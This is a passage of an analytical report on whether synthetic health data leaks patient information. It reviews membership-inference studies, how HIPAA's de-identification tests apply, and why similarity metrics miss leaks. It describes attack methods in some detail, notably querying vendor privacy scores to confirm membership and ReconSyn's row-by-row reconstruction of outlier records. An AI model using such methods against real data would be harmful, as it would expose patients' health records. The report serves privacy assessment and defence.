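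The researchers conclude that each type of generator makes 2–5% of the training set perfectly detectable. Some of that is probably chance. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing and used half of that as non-members, so a table of 1,000 rows supplied only 100 non-members. Even if a generator leaked nothing, about 1% of members would outscore all 100 by chance, and the best of a dozen unrelated attacks would reach about 3%. This effect is smaller for larger tables. PATEGAN's score of 2.7% also suggests that chance plays a part, because its formal guarantee should make error-free detection nearly impossible. Either chance or a faulty implementation must explain that score.

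The generators RealTabFormer and TabSyn usually make the most realistic data, and they also leaked the most. Ward, Wang and Cheng found the same pattern using only the Gen-LRA attack: RealTabFormer produced 42 of the 100 datasets with the highest AUCs. A hospital that picks a generator for the quality of its output may therefore pick one that leaks more than most.

In *Risk In Context*, Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a newer way to make synthetic tables. The user puts real rows into the prompt of a large pre-trained model and asks for more like them, instead of training a generator. They gave three such models 32, 64 or 128 rows from each of 35 public datasets, and trained older methods on the same rows for comparison.

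| Method | AUC of the best attack | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CTGAN, trained on the rows | 0.580 | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 0.587 | 5.4% |
| TabPFN v2, prompted | 0.620 | 6.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.667 | 18.1% |
| SMOTE, which blends pairs of similar rows | 0.831 | 43.8% |

With only 32 members to find, the best of 13 unrelated attacks would reach an AUC of about 0.58 by chance even if nothing leaked, so the figures for CTGAN and GPT-4o mini are hard to tell from noise. Chance can't explain the results for LLaMA or SMOTE. LLaMA's results varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points around its 18.1% average. Because the real rows are in the prompt, the model can leak them without having memorised anything, just as it can when it rewrites a clinical note.

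Byun and colleagues looked more closely at the four datasets with the most leakage, which covered concrete, ship engines, solar flares and white wine. None was medical. LLaMA's AUC on these was 0.814 overall but 0.979 for rows with rare values, meaning values found in no more than 5% of rows. Asking for 10 rows at a time instead of 100 cut the AUC for those rows to 0.740, mostly because the model stopped producing rare values. The smaller requests also nearly eliminated the relationships between columns, which are usually what researchers want from synthetic data.

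The attacks keep improving. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026) describes one that treats each synthetic row as a string of characters and looks for memorised runs of digits. It identified almost perfectly whose records had been used to train some of the latest generators based on language models, whose leaks older attacks had failed to detect. Ward also found that attacks on one table at a time understate the risk when a person's data are spread over several linked tables, which is how hospitals store admissions, prescriptions and test results.

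### Results for text

To test whether synthetic text leaks information about the training data, researchers often add a made-up passage, called a *canary*, to that data and later try to detect it. When the attacker can query the model directly, strange canaries work best, such as a string of unrelated words. Before training, a language model assigns such a string a very low probability (high perplexity), so training on it changes that probability noticeably.

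In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for someone who sees only the text a model generates. They varied how often each canary appeared in the training data, then looked for traces of it in the output. The attacks showed that synthetic text can leak significant information about the data used to train the model. But stranger canaries were harder to detect, because a model asked for realistic film reviews or news stories is unlikely to produce gibberish, even if it has memorised some. The canaries that left the clearest traces began with ordinary text, which the model was likely to generate, and ended with something improbable.

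A hospital that tests its generator by planting nonsense strings could therefore get a falsely reassuring result. Real notes about unusual patients are more like the effective canaries. The transplant patient's discharge summary opens like thousands of others and only then mentions his rare disorder, so a request for ordinary discharge summaries could lead the generator to draw on his. Meeus and colleagues stress that such an audit gives only a lower bound on the risk, because someone else may have a better attack.

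### Why did the attacks fail on intensive care data?

The strongest evidence that synthetic health data can resist these attacks comes from *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers trained four generators on up to about 21,000 intensive care stays from the MIMIC-IV hospital database. Each stay consisted of nine measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and glucose, at 288 points in time. Each generator produced 20,000 synthetic stays, and the researchers tried a range of attacks, including DOMIAS, with and without reference data.

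When a generator was trained on more than 500 stays, no attack did better than chance. Below that number, some attacks succeeded, especially against a diffusion model that had overfitted badly. The researchers got the same results for basic patient details such as age, sex and marital status. They conclude that synthetic clinical data can count as anonymous "under reasonable and verifiable conditions". A hospital with 10,000 admissions would be well above the 500-stay threshold.

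The amount of training data accounts for only part of the contrast with other studies. Byun and colleagues never used more than 128 rows, and most of their generators leaked less as the number rose. Van Breugel and colleagues also saw AUCs fall almost to 0.5 with large training sets. In the *Synth-MIA* tests, bigger training sets went with less leakage, but the correlation was only −0.24, so size explained about 6% of the variation.

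The choice of measure matters more for unusual patients. Zhumagambetov and colleagues mainly report average AUCs, and their other figures come from an attack that flags half of the patients tested. Neither would reveal a small group of exposed people. The imaginary generator that exposed 200 patients in 10,000 would have had an AUC of 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Some of the attacks were also too weak for their failure to mean much. The researchers tested the attacks by replacing the synthetic data with the actual training data, which should make membership easy to detect. Two attacks, including one version of DOMIAS, still failed on the time series when there were more than 250 stays, so they could not be expected to detect membership from synthetic data. The other attacks mostly passed this check, which makes their failures on synthetic data stronger evidence, but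 the researchers did not try Gen-LRA.

The kind of data also matters. Thousands of patients have similar heart rates and blood pressures. Before running most of the attacks, the researchers also compressed each stay's 2,592 readings into 40 numbers, which would tend to smooth out anything unusual. The records had no diagnoses or operations, which are what make the transplant patient recognisable.

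The attacks that had worked earlier in the same study worked about as well when the researchers took their reference data from a separate database covering other American hospitals. An attacker therefore doesn't need a leak from the hospital that made the synthetic data and can use similar records from elsewhere.

Zhumagambetov and colleagues acknowledge that they trained on a single source dataset, that attacks can establish only a minimum risk, and that their safety margin will probably shrink as attacks improve. Their study is good evidence that a stranger can't pick out a typical intensive care patient from synthetic vital signs. To find out whether the transplant patient is safe, a hospital would have to include diagnoses and operations, choose its most unusual patients in advance as *Achilles' Heels* recommends, and count how many of them the best available attacks identify at a very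 low false-positive rate.

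## Would synthetic data pass the HIPAA tests?

A hospital could try every known attack on its synthetic file and still not know whether HIPAA lets it publish the file. HHS designed both tests for edited versions of real records, not for records produced by a generator. Almost any synthetic table can pass Safe Harbor, even one that contains a recognisable patient. Under Expert Determination, the expert can detect that patient, but this depends largely on what the expert decides to look for.

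### What OCR has said

OCR's de-identification guidance doesn't mention synthetic data or trained generators, and as of December 2026 OCR has not explained how either test applies to them. *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data* (Pilgram, Ko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what privacy regulators had published on synthetic data and found guidelines only from Britain, Singapore and South Korea.

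*HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) lists the Privacy Rule changes that HHS published in November 2026: a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to health apps, online fee schedules and disclosures to social services. None concerns synthetic data. HHS took almost six years to turn its proposal for these changes into a final rule, according to Alder's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (2026), so a rule on synthetic data is unlikely to come quickly. OCR sent healthcare organisations a letter about AI in January 2025, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, but it concerns discrimination.

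OCR came closest in HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), which proposes how organisations must secure electronic PHI. *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Requires AI Governance*, a summary by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, reports that the proposal covers PHI in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a regulated organisation holds. OCR therefore seems to accept that a model can contain PHI. But the Security Rule governs how PHI is protected and doesn't decide what counts as PHI, and the proposal is not yet law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), HHS now aims to finish it in July 2027, and the firm expects only the less controversial parts to survive.

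### Does a hospital need to run the tests at all?

Some writers think HIPAA doesn't cover synthetic data. OpenMined's *Of Legal Tangles and Synthetic Datasets Part 4*, from a non-profit that builds privacy tools, argues that synthetic data is not any individual's real information, so a hospital can share it without a contract. *medigan* (2022), a paper about a library of medical image generators, reads HIPAA as governing the real data used to train a generator but not the generator's output, though it still recommends de-identifying the real data before training.

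One of HHS's examples partly supports them. HHS says that if a health plan reports that its members' average age is 45, the figure is not PHI, even though the plan calculated it from individual members' records. So information made from PHI is not automatically PHI. But HHS's reason is that the average does not identify anybody and could not reasonably be used to do so. The same reasoning applies to a synthetic row only if this is also true of that row. OpenMined's conclusion also depends on the data having been "synthesized safely", which a hospital would have to establish.

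Labeling data "synthetic" doesn't establish that it is de-identified. For example, a generator that only replays its source records produces "synthetic data" identical to the hospital's own files. A hospital that wants to treat a generator's output as de-identified needs a way to rule this out, and paragraph (b) of the regulation offers only the two tests.

### Safe Harbor and invented people

Safe Harbor's list covers identifiers "of the individual" and of certain people connected with that individual. Suppose a synthetic discharge summary describes Daniel Reyes, admitted on 14 March 2023. If the generator invented him, neither the name nor the admission date belongs to a real patient. Read literally, the rule lets the hospital keep both. AI developers would want the full dates because they show how long after an operation complications appear. Ordinary Safe Harbor data can't show this when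 both happen in the same year.

Nobody can tell an invented name from a copied one by looking at it. When researchers planted five strings of personal details in a set of training notes, three reappeared in the synthetic notes. The hospital could search its source records for a Daniel Reyes, but a match might be a coincidence, and a rewritten note could pair his date with someone else's name. It is simpler to treat every name and date in the synthetic notes as real and delete it, or to leave names and dates out of the training data.

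For a table, deleting the listed columns, shortening the ZIP codes and grouping the oldest ages satisfies items A to Q completely, whatever the generator copied. Those items concern the kind of detail in each column. They have nothing to do with how the generator arrived at it. Imagine that the hospital's generator, trained on its 10,000 admissions, produces this row:

| Detail | The transplant patient's record | The synthetic row | Must the hospital remove it under items A to Q? |
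|---|---|---|---|
| Name and record number | Present | No such columns | Nothing left to remove |
| Age | 47 | 47 | No, only ages over 89 |
| Home | Full ZIP code | First three digits | No, if the area has more than 20,000 residents |
| Date of transplant | Day, month and year | 2023 | No, years can stay |
| Disorder | The rare metabolic disorder | The same | No |
| Operation | Heart transplant | The same | No |
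| Blood pressure | 118/76 | 124/80 | No |

The generator changed his blood pressure but none of the details that identify him. Anyone who has seen the fundraising page can match this row to him about as easily as they could match his real record with the names taken out.

OpenMined's *Of Legal Tangles and Synthetic Datasets Part 2* points out that someone who finds a real phone number in synthetic data can't be sure the HIV status beside it belongs to the same person. This doubt is valuable protection for most synthetic rows, and a scrubbed real record doesn't have it. It protects the transplant patient less, because four details in the row already fit him and probably nobody else. If the row also mentions depression, a reader will tend to believe he has it. If the generator made the depression up, he may be worse off than if it had copied his record accurately.

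### Who would have to notice him?

Only item R or the actual knowledge condition could still keep the row from passing. Item R covers any other unique identifying characteristic, and HHS says a hospital "must ensure" that none remains after it has removed the rest of the list. That strong wording supports reading item R to include his combination of details. The objection is still that somebody would have to search for such combinations, even though HHS calls the method simple.

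The search is also easy to get wrong with synthetic data. The obvious method, looking for combinations that occur only once in the file, can miss a patient the generator has memorised, because the generator may produce many versions of him. If 1 synthetic patient in 10,000 resembles him, a file of 100,000 rows contains about ten versions of him, which look like a small group of similar people. An expert who checks only whether the synthetic file is k-anonymous could also miss him, since this group would pass with *k* = 10. To find him, the hospital would have to compare the rows with its source records or with the local population.

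Of HHS's examples of actual knowledge, the closest to this case is the patient whose multiple birth made the news. That hospital knew about the press coverage and knew the birth was in the record. With a synthetic file, the relevant knowledge may be split among several people. The surgeon knows the man, and perhaps gave money to his appeal, but never sees the file. The data scientist sees a 47-year-old transplant recipient and assumes the software made him up. The hospital would have clear and direct knowledge only if someone saw the row, recognised a real patient in it and realised that an outsider could name him. In a file of 100,000 rows, this will hardly ever happen unless the hospital runs a program to look for matches.

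Safe Harbor gives the hospital a reason not to run a program that looks for real patients' rows in the synthetic data. If the program finds one, the hospital knows about that patient and has to act, but if nobody looks, the file passes. Reading that generators memorise patients probably wouldn't count as actual knowledge either, because HHS says that knowing about published re-identification research doesn't. HHS surely didn't mean to reward ignorance, and a hospital would struggle to claim that it didn't know if its own engineers had warned it about the generator or an outside researcher had told it about a working attack. But a hospital that has received no warning has no duty to test.

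Safe Harbor makes even less sense for the generator itself. A trained model is a long list of numbers, none of which is recognisable as a name or a date. A hospital that applied items A to Q to that list would find nothing to delete, however many patients' records the model had memorised.

### What does "identify" mean when the rows belong to nobody?

Under Expert Determination, the risk must be very small that an anticipated recipient could identify "an individual who is a subject of the information". For synthetic data, it is sensible to count a real patient as a subject if the data reveal something about that patient in particular. The alternative reading, that a synthetic row has no subject, can't be right because every synthetic file would then carry zero risk by definition, including the output of the generator that replays its source records.

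The tests also depend on the word "identify", which fits some attacks much better than others. The table's Safe Harbor column assumes that nobody has told the hospital about a working attack. The markings are an interpretation of the wording, since neither the regulation nor OCR's guidance names these attacks.

| What an outsider does | Safe Harbor | Expert Determination |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts a patient's real name or record number | Clearly covered | Clearly covered |
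| Extracts a near-copy without listed identifiers and matches it to a name | Arguable | Clearly covered |
| Works out that a named person was in the source records (membership inference) | Outside | Arguable |
| Works out a fact about a named person more accurately because that person's record was used (attribute inference) | Outside | Arguable |
| Guesses a fact about a named person from a general pattern | Outside | Outside |

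The regulation is easy to apply to extraction. An outsider who gets the near-copy and finds the fundraising page has identified the person by combining the data with other available information, as the regulation describes. The expert must therefore estimate how likely this is.

In membership inference, the attacker starts with a named man's record and never links a name to a synthetic row. On a narrow reading, the attacker has identified nobody, because he already knew who the man was. However, HHS says that a person's name becomes PHI when it appears with an indication that the person was treated at a certain clinic. A successful attack on an HIV clinic's synthetic data gives the attacker that indication about a named man. *The Data Sharing Paradox of Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an insurer compares its customers' records with synthetic data from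 a clinical trial to infer which customers took part. It would be strange if a clinic could not publish its patient list but could publish a file from which an insurer could reconstruct it. This makes the broader reading more convincing, though an expert who took the narrow one would not clearly be breaking the rule.

The best support for the view that the HIPAA test covers attribute inference is HHS guidance on what experts should assess. It lists the routes by which "sensitive knowledge can be inferred", as well as links to named records. But OCR publishes the guidance with a disclaimer that such documents lack the force of law, and the regulation itself mentions only identifying people. The test does not cover guesses from general patterns, like the one about a Vermonter's car, on any reading.

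Companies that sell de-identification services have proposed measuring different risks for synthetic data. Aetion's *Synthetic Data Generation for Implementing the HIPAA Expert Determination Method* (2022) accepts that the usual measure, the chance of matching a record to a real person, suits synthetic data poorly because its rows should not correspond one-to-one with people. It recommends that experts measure membership and attribute disclosure instead, and extend the term "re-identification" to cover all three.

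This is better than ignoring those risks, but dropping the usual measure would be a mistake. Aetion says that the one-to-one link is missing when the generator works well, but a generator that works poorly produces near-copies. The broad definition is also voluntary, so one expert could fail a file because of membership inference while another passed it after checking only for near-copies, and both could cite the rule or the guidance.

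Both should at least look beyond the average patient. HHS says that an expert will try to find the record most vulnerable to identification. For a synthetic file, the sensible equivalent is the most vulnerable person in the source records, because that is who could be harmed. An expert who followed this approach would pick out the transplant patient before running any attack.

### Who is the anticipated recipient?

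If the file goes to one university group under contract, the expert can judge what those researchers know and what they have promised. But if the hospital lets anyone query the generator online, the anticipated recipients are everybody, including the transplant patient's employer, his insurer and everyone who saw his appeal. The expert then has to assume that some recipient already knows each public fact about him and many private ones.

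An AI company that trains a public chatbot on the file falls between these cases. The company receives the file, while the public receives only the chatbot's answers. An expert reading the rule literally could assess only the company's staff, because the rule doesn't mention people further down the chain. But a hospital that sells data for a public model knows that the public will use it. If the chatbot could repeat the near-copy, the public would be receiving information from the file, and it would be hard to call the public an unanticipated recipient.

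A careful expert who included the public would have to predict what a model that doesn't yet exist will retain, because the determination has to come before the hospital releases the file, and the company trains its model afterwards. HHS lets an expert take account of an agreement that limits who can use or receive the data, so the expert could approve the sale on condition that the company tests the model before opening it to the public. But the rule doesn't require the expert to set this condition.

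### Does a clean sample clear the next one?

Suppose the generator has only faintly memorised the transplant patient and produces a near-copy of his record once in 100,000 rows on average. A file of 10,000 rows then has about a 10% chance of containing a near-copy. About nine times out of ten, the expert would examine a file without one and could properly approve it. If the hospital then generated another 50 files of the same size, the chance that at least one contained a near-copy would be over 99%.

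Requests for particular kinds of patient make this worse. An expert's finding about the first file is weak evidence about a file made for a customer who asks only for transplant recipients.

HHS's guidance on expiry dates does allow an expert to approve the method that produced a dataset, not just the dataset itself. This is reasonable for traditional methods. If the hospital deletes the same columns and groups ages into the same bands every month, an expert can approve the procedure once and revisit it from time to time. With synthetic data, the method includes the trained generator, so approval would have to cover anything it might produce in response to any request customers are allowed to make. The expert would need access to the model and the source records, and probably a cap on how many rows anyone could draw. Retraining on next year's patients would create a different generator, which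 could have memorised different people.

The expert must also consider whether recipients could combine a file with earlier releases. Each new sample from a generator that stays online is another release.

A stricter approach would treat the generator as PHI whenever someone could recover identifiable patient information from it. *The Data Sharing Paradox* reports an argument that the risk of re-identification could bring the generating algorithms under HIPAA as well as European law. HIPAA's definition of health information gives this argument some support because it includes information recorded "in any form or medium". Under this approach, the hospital would need an expert to approve the model before giving anyone a copy, even if every file it had generated so far had passed.

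### Is HIPAA too strict, too lax or flexible enough?

In the best-known legal analysis, *Privacy and Synthetic Datasets* (2019), Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger argue that some privacy statutes overstate the risk of synthetic data leaking information and block safe sharing, while others understate it and permit unsafe sharing. They consider synthetic data a valid alternative to raw data but "not a cure-all", and recommend combining it with differential privacy.

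HHS acknowledges that de-identified data keep a small risk of identification, so OpenMined's account of this debate is wrong to put HIPAA on the strict side and say that even a minuscule chance of identification would prohibit release. But Bellovin and colleagues' complaint does fit Safe Harbor, which can be both too strict and too lenient on the same file. It can require a hospital to delete Daniel Reyes's invented name, which protects nobody, while letting it release a near-copy of a real man's record a few rows below unchanged.

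Later legal scholars mostly worry that the law will be too lax. Reitinger warns that some statutes will accept "vanilla" synthetic data (made without differential privacy or any similar protection) before anyone has analysed the risk, and thinks it probably shouldn't be acceptable for health data. Cofone and colleagues point out that turning real data into synthetic data may make patients harder to identify but also take the data outside privacy law, so that patients lose its protection. They add that when a developer generates extra members of a small group to balance a dataset, the new profiles can too closely resemble the few real people they are based on. A hospital that generated extra records of transplant recipients would run that risk. Pilgram and colleagues cite critics who call synthetic data a "widening legal loophole" for insurers and technology companies, but answer that regulators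 have begun to issue guidance. That is a fair answer for the three countries they cover, but it doesn't help with HIPAA.

Practitioners tend to think Expert Determination can handle synthetic data. Datavant's *The Value of Synthetic Data in Healthcare* says any well-designed generator should produce output that counts as very low risk under HIPAA. Attack studies give reason to doubt this, since the generators that made the most realistic tables also tended to leak the most. The company's more cautious *Where AI Meets Health Data Privacy* acknowledges that a trained model is too opaque for an expert to assess by inspection. It suggests testing the model, keeping it in a controlled environment, or de-identifying the training data so thoroughly that anything the model reveals is still de-identified.

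De-identifying the training data is the most practical of these suggestions, because the expert can then reason about records instead of a model. But if the hospital only applies Safe Harbor before training, the generator can still learn the transplant patient's age, area, disorder and operation, and it produces the same near-copy as before. An expert who made those details vaguer first, or removed his record, would protect him. Datavant's proposed test of the model is weaker. The expert compares the model's accuracy on its training data with its accuracy on the 20% of records held back, and treats similar results as a sign that it hasn't memorised anyone. But Li and colleagues' language models had memorised a good deal of patient text while their performance on unseen records was still improving.

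The regulation limits the expert's freedom in one way, by requiring methods that rest on "generally accepted" statistical and scientific principles. Statisticians have had decades to agree on how to assess an edited table. For synthetic data, *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* (2026), a review centred on cardiology, finds no robust and objective way to decide whether a dataset differs enough from its source to count as anonymous, and calls its status under HIPAA "legally ambiguous". Anonymity is a higher bar than HIPAA sets, since an expert has to show only that the risk is very small. But the review also reports that most published studies of synthetic data don't evaluate privacy risk, so an expert has little accepted practice to follow.

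## Do the usual privacy measurements detect leakage?

To show that a synthetic file carries very little risk, an expert has to measure that risk. Most companies that sell synthetic data measure how close the synthetic records are to the source records, on the theory that a generator that copies patients will produce rows very like theirs. These similarity metrics can detect a file made up mostly of copies, but they often miss leakage that lets an attacker tell whose records were used to train the generator.

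### Three ways of measuring distance

The hospital first splits its records at random into two halves. It trains the generator on one half and keeps the other as a holdout set. It then compares pairs of records, usually by adding up the gap in each numerical column, plus one for each category that doesn't match. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) defines the three most popular metrics and their pass rules.

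| Metric | What the hospital calculates | When the file passes |
|---|---|---|
| Identical match share (IMS) | How many synthetic records exactly match a source record | The holdout set has at least as many matches |
| Distance to closest record (DCR) | The distance from each synthetic record to the most similar source record | The 5th percentile of these distances is at least as large as for the holdout set |
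| Nearest-neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) | The distance to the most similar source record, divided by the distance to the second most similar | The 5th percentile of these ratios is at least as large as for the holdout set |

The test uses a holdout set because real patients resemble one another. Two men of 60 with high blood pressure may have nearly identical records, and a synthetic record close to both is harmless. If the synthetic records are no closer to the source records than the holdout patients' records are, the generator doesn't seem to have copied anyone. Shmatko and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Delphi-2M's synthetic life histories.

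The 5th percentile is the distance that 5% of records fall below, so in a file of 10,000 rows it is roughly the 500th smallest distance. NNDR is meant to give outliers extra protection. A near-copy of the transplant patient would be very close to him and far from everyone else, so its ratio would be near zero.

These metrics are popular because they take little work and look easy to interpret. They don't require anyone to retrain the generator, choose a privacy setting, describe an attacker or make the data less accurate. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, reviewed twelve synthetic data companies. Almost all claimed to comply with laws such as HIPAA, but five offered no formal privacy guarantee and relied on similarity alone. The European Commission has also used these metrics to assess synthetic records of cancer patients.

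### Two files that pass

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) construct two small examples of files that pass all three tests and still expose people. Both begin with ten source records and ten holdout records, each a pair of numbers drawn at random around (0, 0).

In one example, the synthetic file is an exact copy of the holdout set. The file passes because the tests compare the synthetic records' distances with the holdout records' distances, which are identical. But the holdout records also belong to real people, so a hospital that split 20,000 patients in half could publish 10,000 real charts this way. This isn't a realistic danger, because a generator that never saw the holdout set wouldn't produce such a file. The example still proves that a file can pass the tests without being private.

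The other example is more realistic. The file contains the three source records farthest from the centre, each altered very slightly, and 70 copies of (0, 0). None of its rows exactly matches a source record, so it passes IMS. The three near-copies make up only 4.1% of the 73 rows, so the 5th percentile falls among the copies of the central point, which are not unusually close to any source record. The file therefore passes DCR and NNDR too. A file of 10,000 rows could pass in the same way with near-copies of 400 patients, if the other 9,600 rows were not unusually close to any source record. A single near-copy of the transplant patient would hardly move the 5th percentile.

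Several companies sell filters that delete every synthetic row too close to a source record, but such filters can reveal where the source records are. Ganev and De Cristofaro's earlier paper demonstrates this with 100,000 datasets of number pairs, drawn from the true distribution without training any generator. Deleting the rows near source records left holes in the data, and in the sparse outer region each hole marked the location of a real record. Finding records this way works well with two columns and much less well with many, unless the attacker is looking for a particular person.

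### Attacks on files that passed

Yao and colleagues tested whether files made by real generators can pass and still leak. They began with three older generators: IndHist, which draws each column separately; BayNet, which models how columns depend on one another; and CTGAN, a neural network. They trained each one separately on Adult (a sample of the 1994 US census), a Portuguese bank's marketing records, and a sample of the 2011 UK census. For each of the nine pairs of generator and dataset, they used the scoring method from *Achilles' Heels* to choose the 100 most vulnerable records, and ran a membership attack on each using 1,000 shadow models.

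In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic file passed all three tests. In the other two, both involving BayNet, 12% of the UK census files and 0.4% of the bank files failed. But in most combinations, the attack on files that had passed reached an AUC of at least 0.6 (guessing scores 0.5) for a large share of the targets, and at least 0.8 for some. On the UK census data, excluding the files that had failed made no meaningful difference to the attack's success, so failing a test was not a strong sign of leakage either.

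Yao and colleagues had picked likely victims, so they also attacked all 1,000 source records in one combination, BayNet trained on Adult. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. Every file had passed the DCR test, and would have passed it at any other percentile from 0 to 10. A training set of 1,000 is small, and generators tend to leak less when they have more data, so a hospital with 10,000 admissions might have fewer exposed patients, but it would still have no reason to trust the test to find them.

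The results were similar for two newer diffusion generators, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM. Yao and colleagues trained ten models of each kind and made one file from each model. All 20 files passed the DCR test. For most of the files, an attacker who saw only generated data could identify more than 5% of the members tested with no false alarms. An attacker who also had the model's internal numbers could identify more than 20% for all ten TabDDPM models. Each test included 200 non-members, so chance alone would give about 0.5%.

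Some researchers rank generators by average distance instead of applying the pass rule, and treat a larger distance as better privacy. For the diffusion models, the correlation between average distance and the attacks' success ranged from −0.03 to 0.47. A useful privacy score would have a strongly negative correlation, because files farther from the source records would leak less. The 0.47 correlation has the wrong sign, though with ten files it could easily be due to chance.

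The most exposed person in the three older generators' results shows why distance is the wrong thing to measure. That person's record was the only one in the Adult data with "Holland-Netherlands" as the country of birth. The value appeared in 92% of CTGAN's synthetic files when the record was in the training data, and in none when it wasn't. An attacker could skip the shadow models and search the file for "Holland-Netherlands". If the person was equally likely to be in or out of the training data, that search would give the right answer 96% of the time. Yet every file passed, because country is only one of 15 columns. The synthetic rows with that value differed from the real record in other columns and weren't the rows closest to it.

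The transplant patient's rare disorder could identify him in the same way. In a hospital table with 100 columns, a synthetic row could match his age, area, disorder and operation but differ from his record in most other columns. Anyone who had seen his fundraising page would recognise him, even though the row's distance from his record would be large.

### When the scores themselves leak

The software calculates a similarity score by comparing the synthetic file with the real records, so the score contains information about those records. Vendors often show customers the scores as evidence of privacy, and some let customers add rows to a file and test it again. Ganev and De Cristofaro found that an attacker can use this service to look up patients.

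The simplest version of the attack takes two queries. Suppose the first finds three exact matches between a synthetic file and the source records. The attacker then adds the record of a man they know about to the synthetic file and runs the test again. If there are now four matches, he was in the source records. To learn an unknown fact, such as whether he has depression, the attacker submits his record once with each possible answer and sees which one produces the extra match. This attack was right every time and took seconds at most. On the same membership task, three established attacks scored AUCs from 0.51 to 0.95 and took 1 to 124 hours.

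A longer attack, ReconSyn, recovers whole records of people the attacker has never heard of. The attacker generates many synthetic files and looks for small, isolated clusters of rows, which are likely to lie near the records of unusual people. The attacker then submits one of these rows together with about 100 copies of a common row whose distance is already known. The score summarizes the whole file, but because the common row's distance is known, the attacker can work out the distance of the single row. The attacker then changes that row one column at a time and keeps the changes that reduce its distance. When the distance reaches zero, the row is an exact copy of somebody's record.

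The ReconSyn attack recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in the source records, across five generators and four datasets. Much of the leakage came from the privacy scores. Ganev and De Cristofaro also tested the attack on a generator that picked a random value for each column and so couldn't memorise anyone's record. The attack still recovered about 79% of the source records in a small dataset.

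The attack needs a lot of access, up to 5,000 rounds of generating and scoring. When the attacker had just one file and its scores, ReconSyn recovered none of the outliers in the larger datasets and 8–17% in the smallest, where most of its guesses were wrong. A hospital can avoid the problem by keeping the scores to itself, which HIPAA allows. Vendors have a harder choice, because customers who can't see the scores have to trust the vendor's claim that the data are private.

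### What would a panel of experts measure?

*Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services* (2024), a report by the Synthetic Data Expert Group of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), says that distance-based metrics "alone" are known to be ineffective at protecting "all privacy concerns". Ganev and De Cristofaro overstate this when they report that the FCA considers similarity metrics ineffective. The FCA published the report, but a disclaimer says that it doesn't represent the regulator's views. The report also suggests checking each synthetic transaction and discarding any that recreates a real one, which is a similarity filter. The group's later report, *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), says there is no universal privacy metric and advises firms to combine several metrics with simulated attacks.

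*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to agree on better measurements. Thirteen privacy specialists rated eleven recommendations in three anonymous rounds and agreed on ten. One of the ten was that nobody should report privacy using a similarity metric alone.

Their reason is that a synthetic row's closeness to a real record matters only when the real person is identifiable. A row that closely resembles the record of an ordinary patient with high blood pressure probably harms nobody, so similarity metrics can raise false alarms as well as miss real leaks.

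Identity disclosure, the chance of correctly putting a name to a record, is the traditional measure for edited data. Experts compare their estimate with a threshold based on the levels of risk accepted in earlier data releases. El Emam and colleagues explain that the method doesn't carry over easily to synthetic data, because a synthetic row may match the transplant patient on age, area and operation while the generator made up the rest. A useful estimate would have to separate matches that reveal something true from those that don't, and the panel found no existing metric that defines identity disclosure successfully for synthetic data. This is a problem for HIPAA because Expert Determination requires experts to assess the risk of identification.

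The panel recommends measuring membership and attribute disclosure instead. For membership, it starts from the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged people who really are members (precision) with the share of members whom the attacker flags (recall). An attacker who ignores the data and flags everybody already gets a fairly high F1, so the panel subtracts that baseline:

relative F1 = (attacker's F1 − baseline F1) ÷ (1 − baseline F1)

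If half the candidates are members, the baseline is 0.67. An attack with an F1 of 0.73 would then have a relative score of about 0.2, which the study proposed as a starting point for deciding what is acceptable. The study also chose 0.2 because several earlier papers had used it. This was the only recommendation the panel did not endorse, and its final rating was "uncertain". Panellists objected that there was too little evidence for the number and that people would apply it without thinking about the setting. An expert can therefore cite 0.2 as a threshold others have used, but not as one that specialists agree is safe.

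Relative F1 can also be low when some patients are badly exposed. The imaginary generator exposes 200 of its 10,000 patients completely and reveals nothing about the rest. If there are also 10,000 non-members, flagging only the 200 gives an F1 of 0.04, because the attacker misses nearly all the members. The attacker gets the best F1 by flagging everyone, which is the baseline, so the relative score is zero.

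To assess attribute disclosure, the panel would compare how well an attacker can predict a fact about people in the source records with how well the same method works on people in the holdout set. The holdout result shows what anyone could infer from general patterns, like the guess about a Vermonter's car. The panel would worry only if the gap is large and the predictions about people in the source records are accurate enough to matter.

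In one of the study's experiments, Pilgram and colleagues took ten health datasets with 20 columns each and let an attacker match people on every possible combination of columns, more than a million per dataset. In every dataset, the attack was far less successful with all 20 columns than with the best smaller set, which undermines the common assumption behind DCR that comparing every column gives the worst case. With more columns, the generator is more likely to have changed one of them and spoiled the match. The panel therefore recommends choosing quasi-identifiers and trying all their combinations. Two of the thirteen panelists disagreed, partly because it is hard to say which diagnoses outsiders could know. For example, anyone can see obesity, but even a patient with a rare kidney disease may not know its name.

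### Are the attacks unrealistic?

Defenders of similarity metrics can say that the metrics are only meant for screening, and that strong attacks require information and computing power few outsiders have. Yao and colleagues' main attack needs the target's full record, similar data from the same population, the hospital's method for training the generator, and enough computing power to train 1,000 generators. Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026) add in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* that a company releasing new synthetic data every week from billions of records can't train hundreds of generators before each release.

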